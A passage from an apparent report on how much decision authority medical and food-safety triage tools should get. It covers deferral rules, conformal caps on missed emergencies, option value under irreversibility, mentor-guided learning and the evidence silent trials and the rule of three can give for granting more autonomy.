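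Three hypothetical callers show how this changes the order. The tool rates all three safe, and each faces the same loss if it is wrong.

| Caller | Chance the rating is wrong (p) | Share of errors the nurse would catch (s) | Chance that review prevents an error (p × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd feeling in the chest | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Sudden back pain, possibly an aortic dissection | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
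| Child with a fever | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

If the nurse has time for one review, under Chow's rule it goes to the back pain, the case the tool is most likely to get wrong. Under Okati and colleagues' rule, it goes to the chest complaint, where the nurse would prevent the most harm, and the riskiest caller gets no review. That caller needs a scan, which neither rule includes as an option. A service that ranks cases by the benefit of review should therefore separately list risky cases that its reviewers handle badly.

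Okati and colleagues also show that a tool trained to decide every case can be the wrong one to use when people take some of the cases, because its training should focus on those it will keep. Their rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance the correct answer or what the nurse would decide. A second model therefore has to predict which cases the rule would escalate, and it makes errors of its own. They tested the method on content moderation and scientific discovery, where mistakes are seldom fatal.

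Most of this theory also treats the human side as fixed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on experts' availability as outside its analysis. A night shift with two nurses and a new protocol has both. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) studied linked decisions, such as those made while following one patient for hours. They pointed out that handing control back and forth adds mental load, which may worsen people's decisions in ways that don't show up in records of them working alone. Their remedy is to train the tool first on those records and then again while it works with a person. Mistakes during the second stage were harmless in their simulated driving task, but on a live triage line they would affect patients.

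### Conditional delegation in histopathology

A service can also specify in advance which facts about a case allow the tool to act. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for COBIx, software that classifies large bowel biopsies as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. These biopsies make up about 10% of laboratory tissue requests, and 30% to 40% of them are normal, so pathologists spend a good deal of time confirming that nothing is wrong.

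The proposed workflow first sends slides that COBIx cannot assess to a pathologist. These are blurred slides, samples of the wrong tissue, and samples from transplant patients who may have graft-versus-host disease, which is too rare for COBIx to have learned. If COBIx classifies a remaining slide as abnormal with high confidence, a pathologist reviews it with the result in view. If COBIx's confidence is low, a pathologist reviews the slide and can ask for the result. If COBIx classifies the slide as normal with high confidence, it may issue the report alone, but only if the doctor who took the sample also saw nothing abnormal through the endoscope. If the doctor did see something abnormal, a pathologist decides.

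The endoscopy condition is the best part of the design because it uses evidence that is not on the slide. Suppose one in 1,000 of COBIx's confident normal results is wrong, and the endoscopist would have noticed something in 90% of those cases. About one in 10,000 of the automated reports would then be wrong.

Nobody has yet measured the error rate of the full workflow that Jia and colleagues propose. They cite a breast-screening study of a simpler version, in which the tool decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for unaided radiologists. Jia and colleagues also warn that automating a third of the slides frees much less than a third of the pathologists' time, because normal slides are the quickest to read. A review budget should therefore be measured in minutes of reading time rather than number of cases.

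### Capping the misses

A service that minimises expected cost may accept more deaths if reviewers become expensive enough. Some services will prefer to set a hard cap on fatal errors and use costs only to choose among the policies that meet it. Conformal risk control can turn such a cap into a cut-off. For example, *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) applies it to chest X-rays to limit how often a system leaves out a disease that is present.

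For the telephone line, the service would collect n past callers who turned out to be dangerous cases and have the tool give each a risk score. For any proposed cut-off, R is the share of them who score below it, and whom the tool would have sent home. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the condition that an acceptable cut-off must satisfy:

(n / (n + 1)) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

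Here α is the cap on the miss rate, and B is the largest loss a single case can cause. B is 1 if every miss counts as a loss of 1. The service picks the highest cut-off that passes. With 999 past dangerous callers and a cap of 1%, at most nine of those callers may fall below the cut-off.

The term B / (n + 1) allows for the possibility that the tool will miss the next caller. It also sets a minimum sample size, because n must be at least B/α − 1 even for a tool with no misses. A cap of 1% requires 99 dangerous cases, and a cap of 4 in a million requires about 250,000.

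*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out two conditions for the guarantee. Past and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the loss must never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without the second condition, the true risk can exceed the cap by almost any amount. The miss rate meets this condition because lowering the cut-off never sends more dangerous callers home. The share of sent-home callers who are dangerous can violate it, because lowering the cut-off reduces both the number of misses and the number of people sent home, so the share can rise.

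Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over the calibration samples a service might have drawn, so a service with an unlucky sample can exceed its cap. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) used a stricter method that keeps within the cap with 95% confidence. Its data were 5,037 intensive-care alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of them false. The tool could keep an alarm, silence it or refer it for review, and the cap applied to the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. With a 5% cap, it silenced 75% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones in the benchmark's official test set. A 2% cap was almost never achievable with the data available.

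The denominator matters here too. In a larger internal test with a 10% cap, the tool silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16%. It still met the cap, which limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, because it silenced more than 10,000 alarms in total, but a nurse would care more about the 16%. Searching over more candidate cut-offs can also make a cap harder to certify, because the method requires stronger evidence for each candidate as the number of candidates grows. In one set of tests, a search over 30 candidates certified a 5% cap in seven of 15 runs, while a search over 885 did so in only one.

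A cap on the average error rate can hide much worse results among dangerous cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, took a model trained on one group of lung cancer patients and applied it to 123 others, of whom 28 died within two years. The triage rule had to include the true outcome in its predictions for about 90% of patients, a share known as coverage, and it cleared a patient without review if it predicted only survival. After Li and colleagues adjusted the model's scores to the new group's lower death rate, overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and the rule cleared 39% of those who died.

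This is possible because the permitted errors can all fall on the same group. If a share α of all cases may be wrong and a share π are dangerous, the guaranteed coverage among dangerous cases is only 1 − α/π, which was 56% for these patients. If 1% of food lots are contaminated and α is 10%, there is no guarantee. Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome reduced the share of deaths cleared without review to 1.7%, but 96% of patients then needed review because there were too few deaths to calibrate on. The formula applies at other hospitals, but these percentages will not carry over because the cohort was small and retrospective.

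Disputed cases raise a similar problem. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examines software that confirms whether a surgeon can see the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. The rate of false confirmations stayed within a cap of about 10% on average, but it was 17% to 21% in videos on which experts disagreed. Adding a separate limit for disputed videos cut one model's rate of correct and timely confirmations from 33% to 11%. This removed most of the benefit of automation, but the added protection is usually worth it when an error cannot be undone.

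### Bad probabilities, unfamiliar cases and full queues

All these cut-offs depend on the tool's scores, and the cost-based ones need the scores to be well-calibrated probabilities. For example, of the ratings to which the tool assigns a 1% chance of error, one in 100 should turn out to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), describes the rule as inappropriate for scores estimated from data, which in practice includes any triage tool's scores.

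The damage this does depends on the threshold. *ConfTriage* (2026), a framework for rating lung nodules with a language model, includes a proof that the extra risk from imperfect probabilities is bounded by the model's average calibration error. That bound is reassuring when the threshold is 5%. But an average error of 0.1 percentage points, which most developers would be pleased with, is 267 times the threshold for a fatal error.

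Unfamiliar cases are more treacherous because the tool may rate them with great confidence. Jia and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident, including on inputs unlike their training data. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends Chow's rule to such inputs. Its result amounts to escalating a case when

r + uk > c

where r is the expected loss if the case is familiar, u is the odds that it is unfamiliar, k is the extra loss from accepting an unfamiliar case instead of escalating it, and c is the cost of escalating a familiar one. If k is $100,000 and c is $30, odds of 3 in 10,000 are enough to justify escalation even when the tool sees no danger at all.

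Estimating u is the hard part. Syed and Yasaei trained a separate score to recognise poor signals. It responded to artificial drift in the heart tracing, falling by 0.32 while the estimated probability of a genuine alarm changed by only 0.003. But using the score to decide which alarms to silence did not improve the results. The share of silenced alarms that were genuine stayed within the 5% cap on average, but it was 7.5% where there was no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% where all signals were present. Syed and Yasaei observe that refusing to silence alarms in the small group without a usable pulse signal would have little downside. A fixed exclusion like the ones for COBIx may therefore protect patients better than another learned score, at least for known gaps.

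The last weakness is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a service produces 200 "safe" ratings an hour and its nurses can check 20. The cost formula may justify reviewing all 200, but 180 will go unchecked. If the least valuable of the 20 reviews prevents an expected loss of $5,000, any further review has to replace one worth that much. The effective c is then $5,000 rather than $30, and the threshold rises from 4 to 625 in a million. Tired or hurried nurses also catch fewer errors, and s depends on how nurses react to seeing the tool's rating.

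Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe a system that escalates a case if the expected harm from the tool's error outweighs the burden of one more review, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. Waiting rises steeply with the backlog. In a simple version of their model, clearing 20 cases involves 21 times as much total waiting as clearing four, so the system escalates less as the queue grows.

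The tool's reliability also has to be estimated from the escalated cases alone, since nobody checks the others. A tool that overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case stops escalating those cases, and so never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues address this with a pessimistic estimate of the tool's accuracy, which leads to more escalation while evidence is limited. They tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and their model assumes that the experts are always right.

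When the queue is full, their model can only accept the tool's answer. That is reasonable for exam questions, but on a triage line it would remove human review on the busiest nights, when nurses are least able to notice a mistake. If no reviewer is free, the service should instead default to giving the higher urgency level to a caller whom the tool would have escalated, and to keeping a doubtful lot in the cold store. Keeping the lot takes up shelf space. Raising the urgency level uses up ambulances, so a telephone service needs enough reviewers that it rarely has to do this.

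## How irreversible harm and learning change the right level

Setting a cut-off for escalation requires knowing roughly how often the tool is wrong. Nobody knows this well before the tool has had any authority, so a service must choose between granting authority now and learning more first. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for land and later for business investment.

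### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, but better information about the area's value may arrive later. They showed that an analyst who ignores the possibility of better information undervalues preservation. Such an analyst leaves out the quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to act on later information and is lost by building now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

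Business investment has the same structure. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms usually cannot recover the money they invest but can postpone investing it. In 1994, he and Avinash Dixit developed this into a general theory in which the opportunity to invest is like a financial option that the firm uses up by investing.

Suppose, for example, that a telephone service could let a triage tool act without approval for two years. Autonomy brings a gain of 1 a year in staff time and faster care, but there is a 20% chance that the tool is unsafe and also does harm worth 5 a year. The expected value of each year is 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so committing to both years is worth 0. If the service instead waits a year, learns for certain whether the tool is safe, and uses it in the second year only if it is, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

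Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two measures that people often confuse:

- The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it.
- The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best result when the service can wait and learn, minus the best result when it must decide now or never.

The quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are both 0.8 here, because without learning every course of action is worth 0. They differ if the chance that the tool is unsafe is only 10%. Each period of use is then worth 0.5 on average, so committing at once is worth 1 over two periods. Waiting is worth 0.9 with learning and 0.5 without it. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.4, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because committing at once is better than waiting. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance that the tool is unsafe exceeds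 one in nine.

Irreversibility therefore counts against a choice but does not rule it out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that an outright ban on irreversible choices was never part of the original argument. They also warned against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit at the end. An analysis that allows for later choices and information already includes it.

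### What can be undone in triage

In these models, the commitment itself is irreversible. A triage service can later withdraw a tool's authority, but it cannot undo a caller's death. Whether the argument fits therefore depends on whether it concerns a single case or the policy for all cases.

The argument for waiting fits the corned beef lot almost perfectly. Shipping is the irreversible step, the laboratory result arrives whether or not the plant ships, and a hold lets the manager act on that result. For the woman with the odd feeling in her chest, waiting is partly irreversible because heart muscle may be dying. It may also reveal very little. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Another hour on the telephone will not settle whether she is having a heart attack, but an ECG might. Sending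 someone is usually the action that keeps options open for her.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies both economic theories to AI, with cancer treatment among the examples. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation and neglect the value of later information. This is a fair criticism of a tool that rates a lot without considering whether to hold it. But a tool that maximises expected value would also recommend the hold if it took the future test result into account.

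The theory needs changing when it is applied to the policy. Suppose the service in the two-period example can withdraw authority after the first period, and that a year of use always reveals whether the tool is safe. Starting at once is then worth 0 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. Waiting has the same total value, so there is no longer a premium on delay.

If the tool is unsafe, callers still suffer harm worth 5 in the first year, and withdrawing the tool's authority repairs none of it. Starting at once therefore carries a one-in-five chance of a net loss of 4, which waiting avoids. A service that caps fatal errors as well as considering averages has reason to prefer waiting, even though the totals for the two options are equal.

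The service may also fail to notice. Let f be the chance that a fault comes to light during the first period. An unsafe tool then stays in use for the second period with probability 0.2(1 − f), at a net loss of 4, so starting at once is worth

0.8 − 0.2(1 − f) × 4 = 0.8f

If f is zero, the service never learns that it should withdraw the tool, so the right to withdraw it has a value of 0, just as if the service had signed an unbreakable two-year contract. For triage policy, then, irreversibility matters through the harm done before anyone finds the fault, which depends on how many cases the tool handles in that time and how severe the outcome of each error is.

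### Knowledge that comes only from use

Waiting was worth 0.8 only because the service learned something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires the irreversible step, which they call dependent, from independent learning, which does not. Learning is dependent when an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. It is independent when biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. When development is the only way to learn, the case for some development is stronger.

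The same distinction divides two economic analyses of how fast society should adopt AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a new technology raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt once its immediate gain exceeds

μλη × (the lasting loss if it cannot switch back)

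where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should join, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

The process can be very slow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive if it is, and half the adopting sectors could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger is still about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement has this odd effect because they assume that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do, while a short delay sacrifices little when growth is fast.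 This result should not be applied to triage without evidence, since a better triage tool would normally miss fewer emergencies.

They also assume that λ doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted. They say this is mostly for simplicity, and concede in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that society learns whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. In its two-period model, society adopts AI for a share x of its uses in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out is also x. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and the alternative "lab learning". With the payoffs of the two-period example, a first-period trial on a share x of cases is worth 0.8x if the service can reverse it, so full use is best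 and waiting is worth nothing.

If adoption is irreversible, the same trial is worth 0.8x(1 − x), because any case handed to an unsafe tool stays with it. The best starting share is then x = 1/2, which is worth only 0.2. Irreversibility makes Gans's planner more cautious if the technology looks good at the outset. A planner who expects a loss may still adopt a little, purely to learn about the technology.

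If adoption is reversible and full use reveals whether the tool is safe, the value of learning makes starting worthwhile in the example until the chance that the tool is unsafe reaches one in three. (The January 2024 draft prints the general formula with a sign error, which would put the limit at one in two.) At 30%, the first year has an expected loss of 0.5 and the second an expected gain of 0.7. Adding these figures assumes that the gain can make up for the loss, but the callers harmed in the first year are not the people who benefit in the second, so a clinical service would need a better justification than a positive total.

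Triage involves both kinds of learning. In a silent trial, a service runs the tool on real cases while nurses handle the calls as usual, without using its output. The service later compares the tool's ratings with what happened to the patients. This can show how often the tool would have rated a heart attack as indigestion, without exposing anyone to its advice. For that question, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth.

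A silent trial cannot show how people behave once the tool's rating affects their care. Callers may exaggerate to get an ambulance. Patients whom the tool tells to rest may not ring back when they get worse, although they would have if a nurse had asked them to. Gans argues that laboratory tests can identify the direct effects of AI but not the effects that arise as people adapt to it.

Giving the tool more authority can also reduce what a service learns, a possibility that Gans's model excludes. If the tool sends callers home by itself, the service can no longer compare its decisions with those of a nurse who handles every call, and it may never connect a death two days later with the call. In both models, a period without bad news counts as evidence of safety, but a telephone line that does not follow up the people it sends home may go a month without bad news only because nobody checked.

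### A small supervised trial

Small trials limit harm, but in Gans's model a trial on 5% of cases would be worth only 0.04. Fisher and Hanemann were responding to a model with the opposite assumption, that any development, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, a 5% trial would be worth almost 0.8. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the policy depends on how much information each extra unit of development produces, and in particular on how quickly the returns diminish.

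In triage, supervision affects this as much as size does. Suppose an unsafe tool handling every call for a year would wrongly reassure 50 callers in danger, which accounts for the harm of 5. Without supervision, each of these errors has a 10% chance of being discovered. If a nurse checks every rating before it takes effect, she catches 80% of the errors, and each one she catches shows that the tool is unsafe.

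| First-year arrangement | Harm that year if the tool is unsafe | Chance of finding the fault | Value over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, no supervision | 5 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| 10% of calls, no supervision | 0.5 | 41% | 0.33 |
| 10% of calls, nurse checks first | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.78, less the cost of the nurse's time |

The supervised trial gives up the first year's gain from autonomy because a nurse still handles every call, but it keeps nearly all the value of learning and cuts the harm from an unsafe tool to one-fiftieth. A smaller trial without supervision also reduces harm, but the service would more likely than not miss the fault and then extend the tool to everyone.

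These figures are too optimistic because even a safe tool makes mistakes. One error rarely proves that a tool is unsafe, so a real trial would need many more dangerous cases. Supervision also hides some faults, so a trial in which nurses check every rating shows little about what will happen when they stop.

Some faults may appear only when the tool acts by itself, which is a reason to combine stages. Suppose a quarter of all possible faults are of this kind, and a silent or supervised trial finds all the others. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that the tool is unsafe falls from 20% to about 6%. Only live use can reduce it further, and the service can begin with a small share of low-harm cases and telephone those callers afterwards. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favours small experiments that identify harms while the damage can still be limited, so he is not far from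 his opponents on this practical point.

Several economists have turned the idea into rules for regulators. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use any trial results to decide between release and withdrawal. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, because firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too early. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) derives a rule that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation.

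In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that expands a technology over time and may care less about harm than society does. The model combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. They prove that the regulator's best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. This result holds whatever extra information the firm has, and for a wide range of firm preferences. Among rules with that guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The model does not allow scale to fall again, so the ability to reduce autonomy in a staged system is an additional protection that the theorem does not require.

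On a triage line, a speed limit would cap how many cases a day the tool may decide alone. How much this helps depends on whether a fault surfaces after a certain time or a certain number of cases. Suppose a fault causes one extra death in every 10,000 cases. If it takes 60 days to surface regardless of caseload, cutting the tool's load from 1,000 cases a day to 50 reduces the expected deaths before discovery from six to 0.3. If it surfaces only after 60,000 cases, the expected deaths remain at six, and the cap only spreads them over more than three years.

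Food release is closer to the first situation, because illnesses come to light slowly. If the plant released 20 times as many lots this week, it would learn hardly anything more by next week, and 20 times as much food could no longer be recalled. Rare faults in telephone triage are closer to the second. There, a cap needs to come with closer checking of each case, so that reviewers can find the fault from fewer cases.

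### Learning from a mentor when errors are irreparable

A tool may be safe for children with a fever and dangerous for adults with back pain, but the economic models treat it as safe or unsafe as a whole. It may also improve as it sees more cases. Plaut and colleagues, cited earlier on irreparable errors, ask whether such a tool can learn to act alone without causing a catastrophe in the process.

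In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner faces two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which beforehand. If it tries one, it may be stuck with low reward permanently, but if it tries neither, it gives up the chance of high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without help or some further assumption.

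Plaut and colleagues add two. The first is a mentor, whom the learner can ask at any step and who shows what they would do in the present situation. The second, called local generalization, is that advice from one case remains nearly right in a similar one. Suppose the learner is in situation s and copies the action that the mentor would take in situation s′. The resulting increase in the chance of catastrophe is at most

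L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a mentor.

On the telephone line, the algorithm would work roughly as follows. The tool proposes to send a caller home. Among the earlier callers it asked the nurse about, it then finds the most similar one she sent home. If that caller is too different, the tool asks the nurse and follows her decision. Otherwise, it follows its own proposal. It also asks about a random selection of familiar cases to keep learning. The tool would never send anyone home on its own until a nurse had sent home someone similar.

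The total expected damage beyond what the mentor would have caused is then at most L times the similarity threshold times the number of times the tool departs from the mentor's choice. A stricter threshold makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions. Plaut and colleagues prove bounds that hold for any threshold, then choose a threshold that limits both the damage and the number of questions.

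The theorem concerns two totals over T cases. Regret is the reward that the mentor would have earned, starting from the same point, minus what the learner earns. Queries are the times the learner asks for help. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, both grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of features that describe a case. The exponent is always below 1, so regret per case and the share of cases needing a query both shrink towards zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a learner facing irreversible errors and infinitely many possible situations.

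This is encouraging in principle for staged autonomy, because a tool can gain independence case by case without first making the fatal errors it needs to avoid. How quickly it can do so is a separate question. The table sets every constant to 1 and treats the bound as if it were the actual number of queries.

| Features describing a case (n) | Share of the first million cases needing a query | Cases needed before the share falls to 10% |
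|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

A caller's age, symptoms, medicines and history easily add up to more than ten features. Real tools might do much better than this worst case, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing records would help considerably. A triage service could use years of nurses' decisions. Plaut and colleagues still say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

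The theorem also applies only in the limit as the planned number of cases grows, with a stricter threshold for each longer plan, so it does not establish that the tool is safe after any finite number of cases. For a million cases with ten features and constants of 1, the corresponding bound on the extra chance of catastrophe is well above 1 and therefore uninformative. A service that wanted to raise a tool's authority after 10,000 calls would need statistical evidence about those calls.

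The theorem also doesn't make the tool safer than its mentor. A tool that copied the Dutch telephone nurses perfectly would have no regret but would miss the same life-threatening conditions they miss. The mentor must also answer before the tool acts, so the guarantee does not hold on a night when no nurse is free.

The most serious limitation for triage is the algorithm's reliance on a measure of similarity. It requires the exact distance between each new case and earlier ones, and cases that look close must need similar treatment. A torn aorta and a strained muscle can both begin with sudden back pain in a 60-year-old. Two lots of corned beef can have identical cleaning records and temperature logs even though one passed through a slicer with *Listeria* in a crevice. If the data do not separate the two cases, the tool will treat the dangerous one as familiar and will not request help. More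 experience with harmless back pain would make it request help even less often. Where staff already know of such look-alikes, they can use fixed exclusions like those for COBIx, or require a scan or a culture that tells the cases apart.

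## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

Services usually gather evidence about a triage tool in five stages. They test it on past cases, run a silent trial, review every decision before it takes effect, review every decision afterwards, and finally review only a sample. Errors reach patients or customers more easily at each stage, so a service should decide in advance what result would justify moving to the next.

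### From past cases to live decisions

A retrospective test runs the tool on past cases with known outcomes. It harms nobody, and the service can pick hundreds of heart attacks out of its archive instead of waiting for new ones. But archives can mislead. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running predictive models inside hospital records, warns that developers sometimes choose test cases using information that only became available after the prediction. For example, an archive of chest pain calls that excludes callers without a firm diagnosis leaves out many of the callers who were hardest to judge.

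A silent trial uses live data instead. *STEP* (2026), which covers silent trials in digital pathology, specifies that the software does not change during the trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On past cases, the model had a 90% chance of scoring a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. In the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The main cause was a change in image file format, and converting the new images raised the figure to 85%.

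The failed trial recorded no misses because the model had flagged every kidney. A telephone line that sent everyone an ambulance would also record no misses, so the pass criteria need a limit on false alarms. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial, in which it caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and cleared 54% of the others. They needed the second trial because developers cannot test a repair on the same cases they used to make it.

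Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials from 2015 to 2025, and few reported checking the tool's output against the patient's actual condition. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), in which one of the reviewers calls for the trials to be mandatory. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress tests at this stage, using difficult inputs such as scans distorted by metal.

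Food companies can do something similar. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an Institute of Food Technologists interview, Martin Wiedmann and YeonJin Jung of Cornell University recommend running a model alongside the existing safety programme and setting the pass criteria beforehand. The corned beef plant would find few of the tool's misses in such a trial unless it also tested lots that the tool rated safe.

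A silent trial can show that a tool fits a hospital's data and workflow, but *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) calls for a comparative study to test whether acting on the tool's output helps patients. The next stage puts the tool at A2, where a nurse reviews each proposed decision before it takes effect. The service learns how long reviews take and how often nurses change the proposal, but a nurse who has seen the tool's rating no longer gives an independent one. To get independent ratings, the service can ask nurses to rate the caller before they see the tool's rating on a random share of calls.

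At A3, staff begin reviewing the tool's decisions after it has acted. For example, a nurse might call back every caller 30 minutes after the tool sends them home. A3 is the first level at which the service can learn what callers do after the tool has reassured them. If the service later reviews only a sample of cases, the tool is still classed as A3, but there is no longer a second chance to correct most errors. Moving to sampling may therefore need stronger evidence than the promotion to A3.

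Few medical AI products have gone through all of this. HealthDay (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and that researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool makes no serious error in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

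(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error is p ≈ 3/n. A tool with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in those n cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death.

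The choice of denominator again makes a large difference, because only dangerous cases count if the claim is about the miss rate. The table applies the rule to 30,000 cases and to 250 and 1,000, the sizes of two review phases in a Utah prescribing pilot. It uses exact values where there are too few dangerous cases for the approximation to be accurate.

| Cases without a serious error | Bound on errors per case | Bound on the miss rate if 16.4% are dangerous, as in the Dutch chest pain calls | Bound on the miss rate if 1% are dangerous, as in the food example |
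|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 7% (41 dangerous) | about 70% (2 or 3 dangerous) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.8% (164 dangerous) | 26% (10 dangerous) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% (4,920 dangerous) | 1% (300 dangerous) |

After 250 clean lots, a food triage tool could still be missing most contaminated ones. A plant that made one lot a day would need 82 years to produce 30,000. Pooling data on contaminated lots from many plants would be quicker, but Wiedmann and Jung note that companies have few ways to share it.

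Many good tools will also fail a zero-miss test. A tool that misses only 0.2% of dangerous cases has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 300. A service can plan to allow one miss, but it then needs about 474 dangerous cases instead of 300 to establish the same 1% bound.

### Agreement with clinicians

Measuring how often a tool agrees with clinicians is much easier than following up every patient. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a silent deployment in which nurses and junior doctors in Singapore made their decisions first, then consulted a chatbot and recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with the senior physician. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 29 of 131 studies of eye-imaging tools compared the tool with people and used no other reference standard.

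A tool's rate of agreement with nurses goes up when the tool repeats their mistakes, and the rate depends mostly on easy cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 callers have a life-threatening condition and nurses rate six of them as low urgency, close to the Dutch rate. A tool that matched the nurses on the other 980 callers but rated all 20 emergencies as low urgency would agree with them on 986 calls, or 98.6%. A tool that caught all 20 would score 99.4%, less than one percentage point higher. Investigating the disagreements would reveal the first tool's failures, but it would not find the six callers whom both the tool and the nurses missed. To find such callers, the service has to follow up some of those whom both rated as low urgency.

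Pooled results can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Kwong and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, and cited sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup as evidence of the model's safety. But the second silent trial included only six girls' kidneys that needed surgery. With no misses among six, the exact upper bound on the miss rate is 39%. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of five groups, a service needs about 300 dangerous cases from each group.

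### Comparison with current practice

Current practice can still serve as a benchmark if the service judges both the tool and the nurses by what happened to the patients. A non-inferiority test checks whether the tool's miss rate exceeds the nurses' by less than a margin, Δ, that the service chooses beforehand. The tool passes if the 95% upper bound on the difference is below Δ.

Silent trials suit this test well because the tool and the nurse rate the same callers. The number of dangerous cases needed is roughly

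n = 6.2 × d / Δ²

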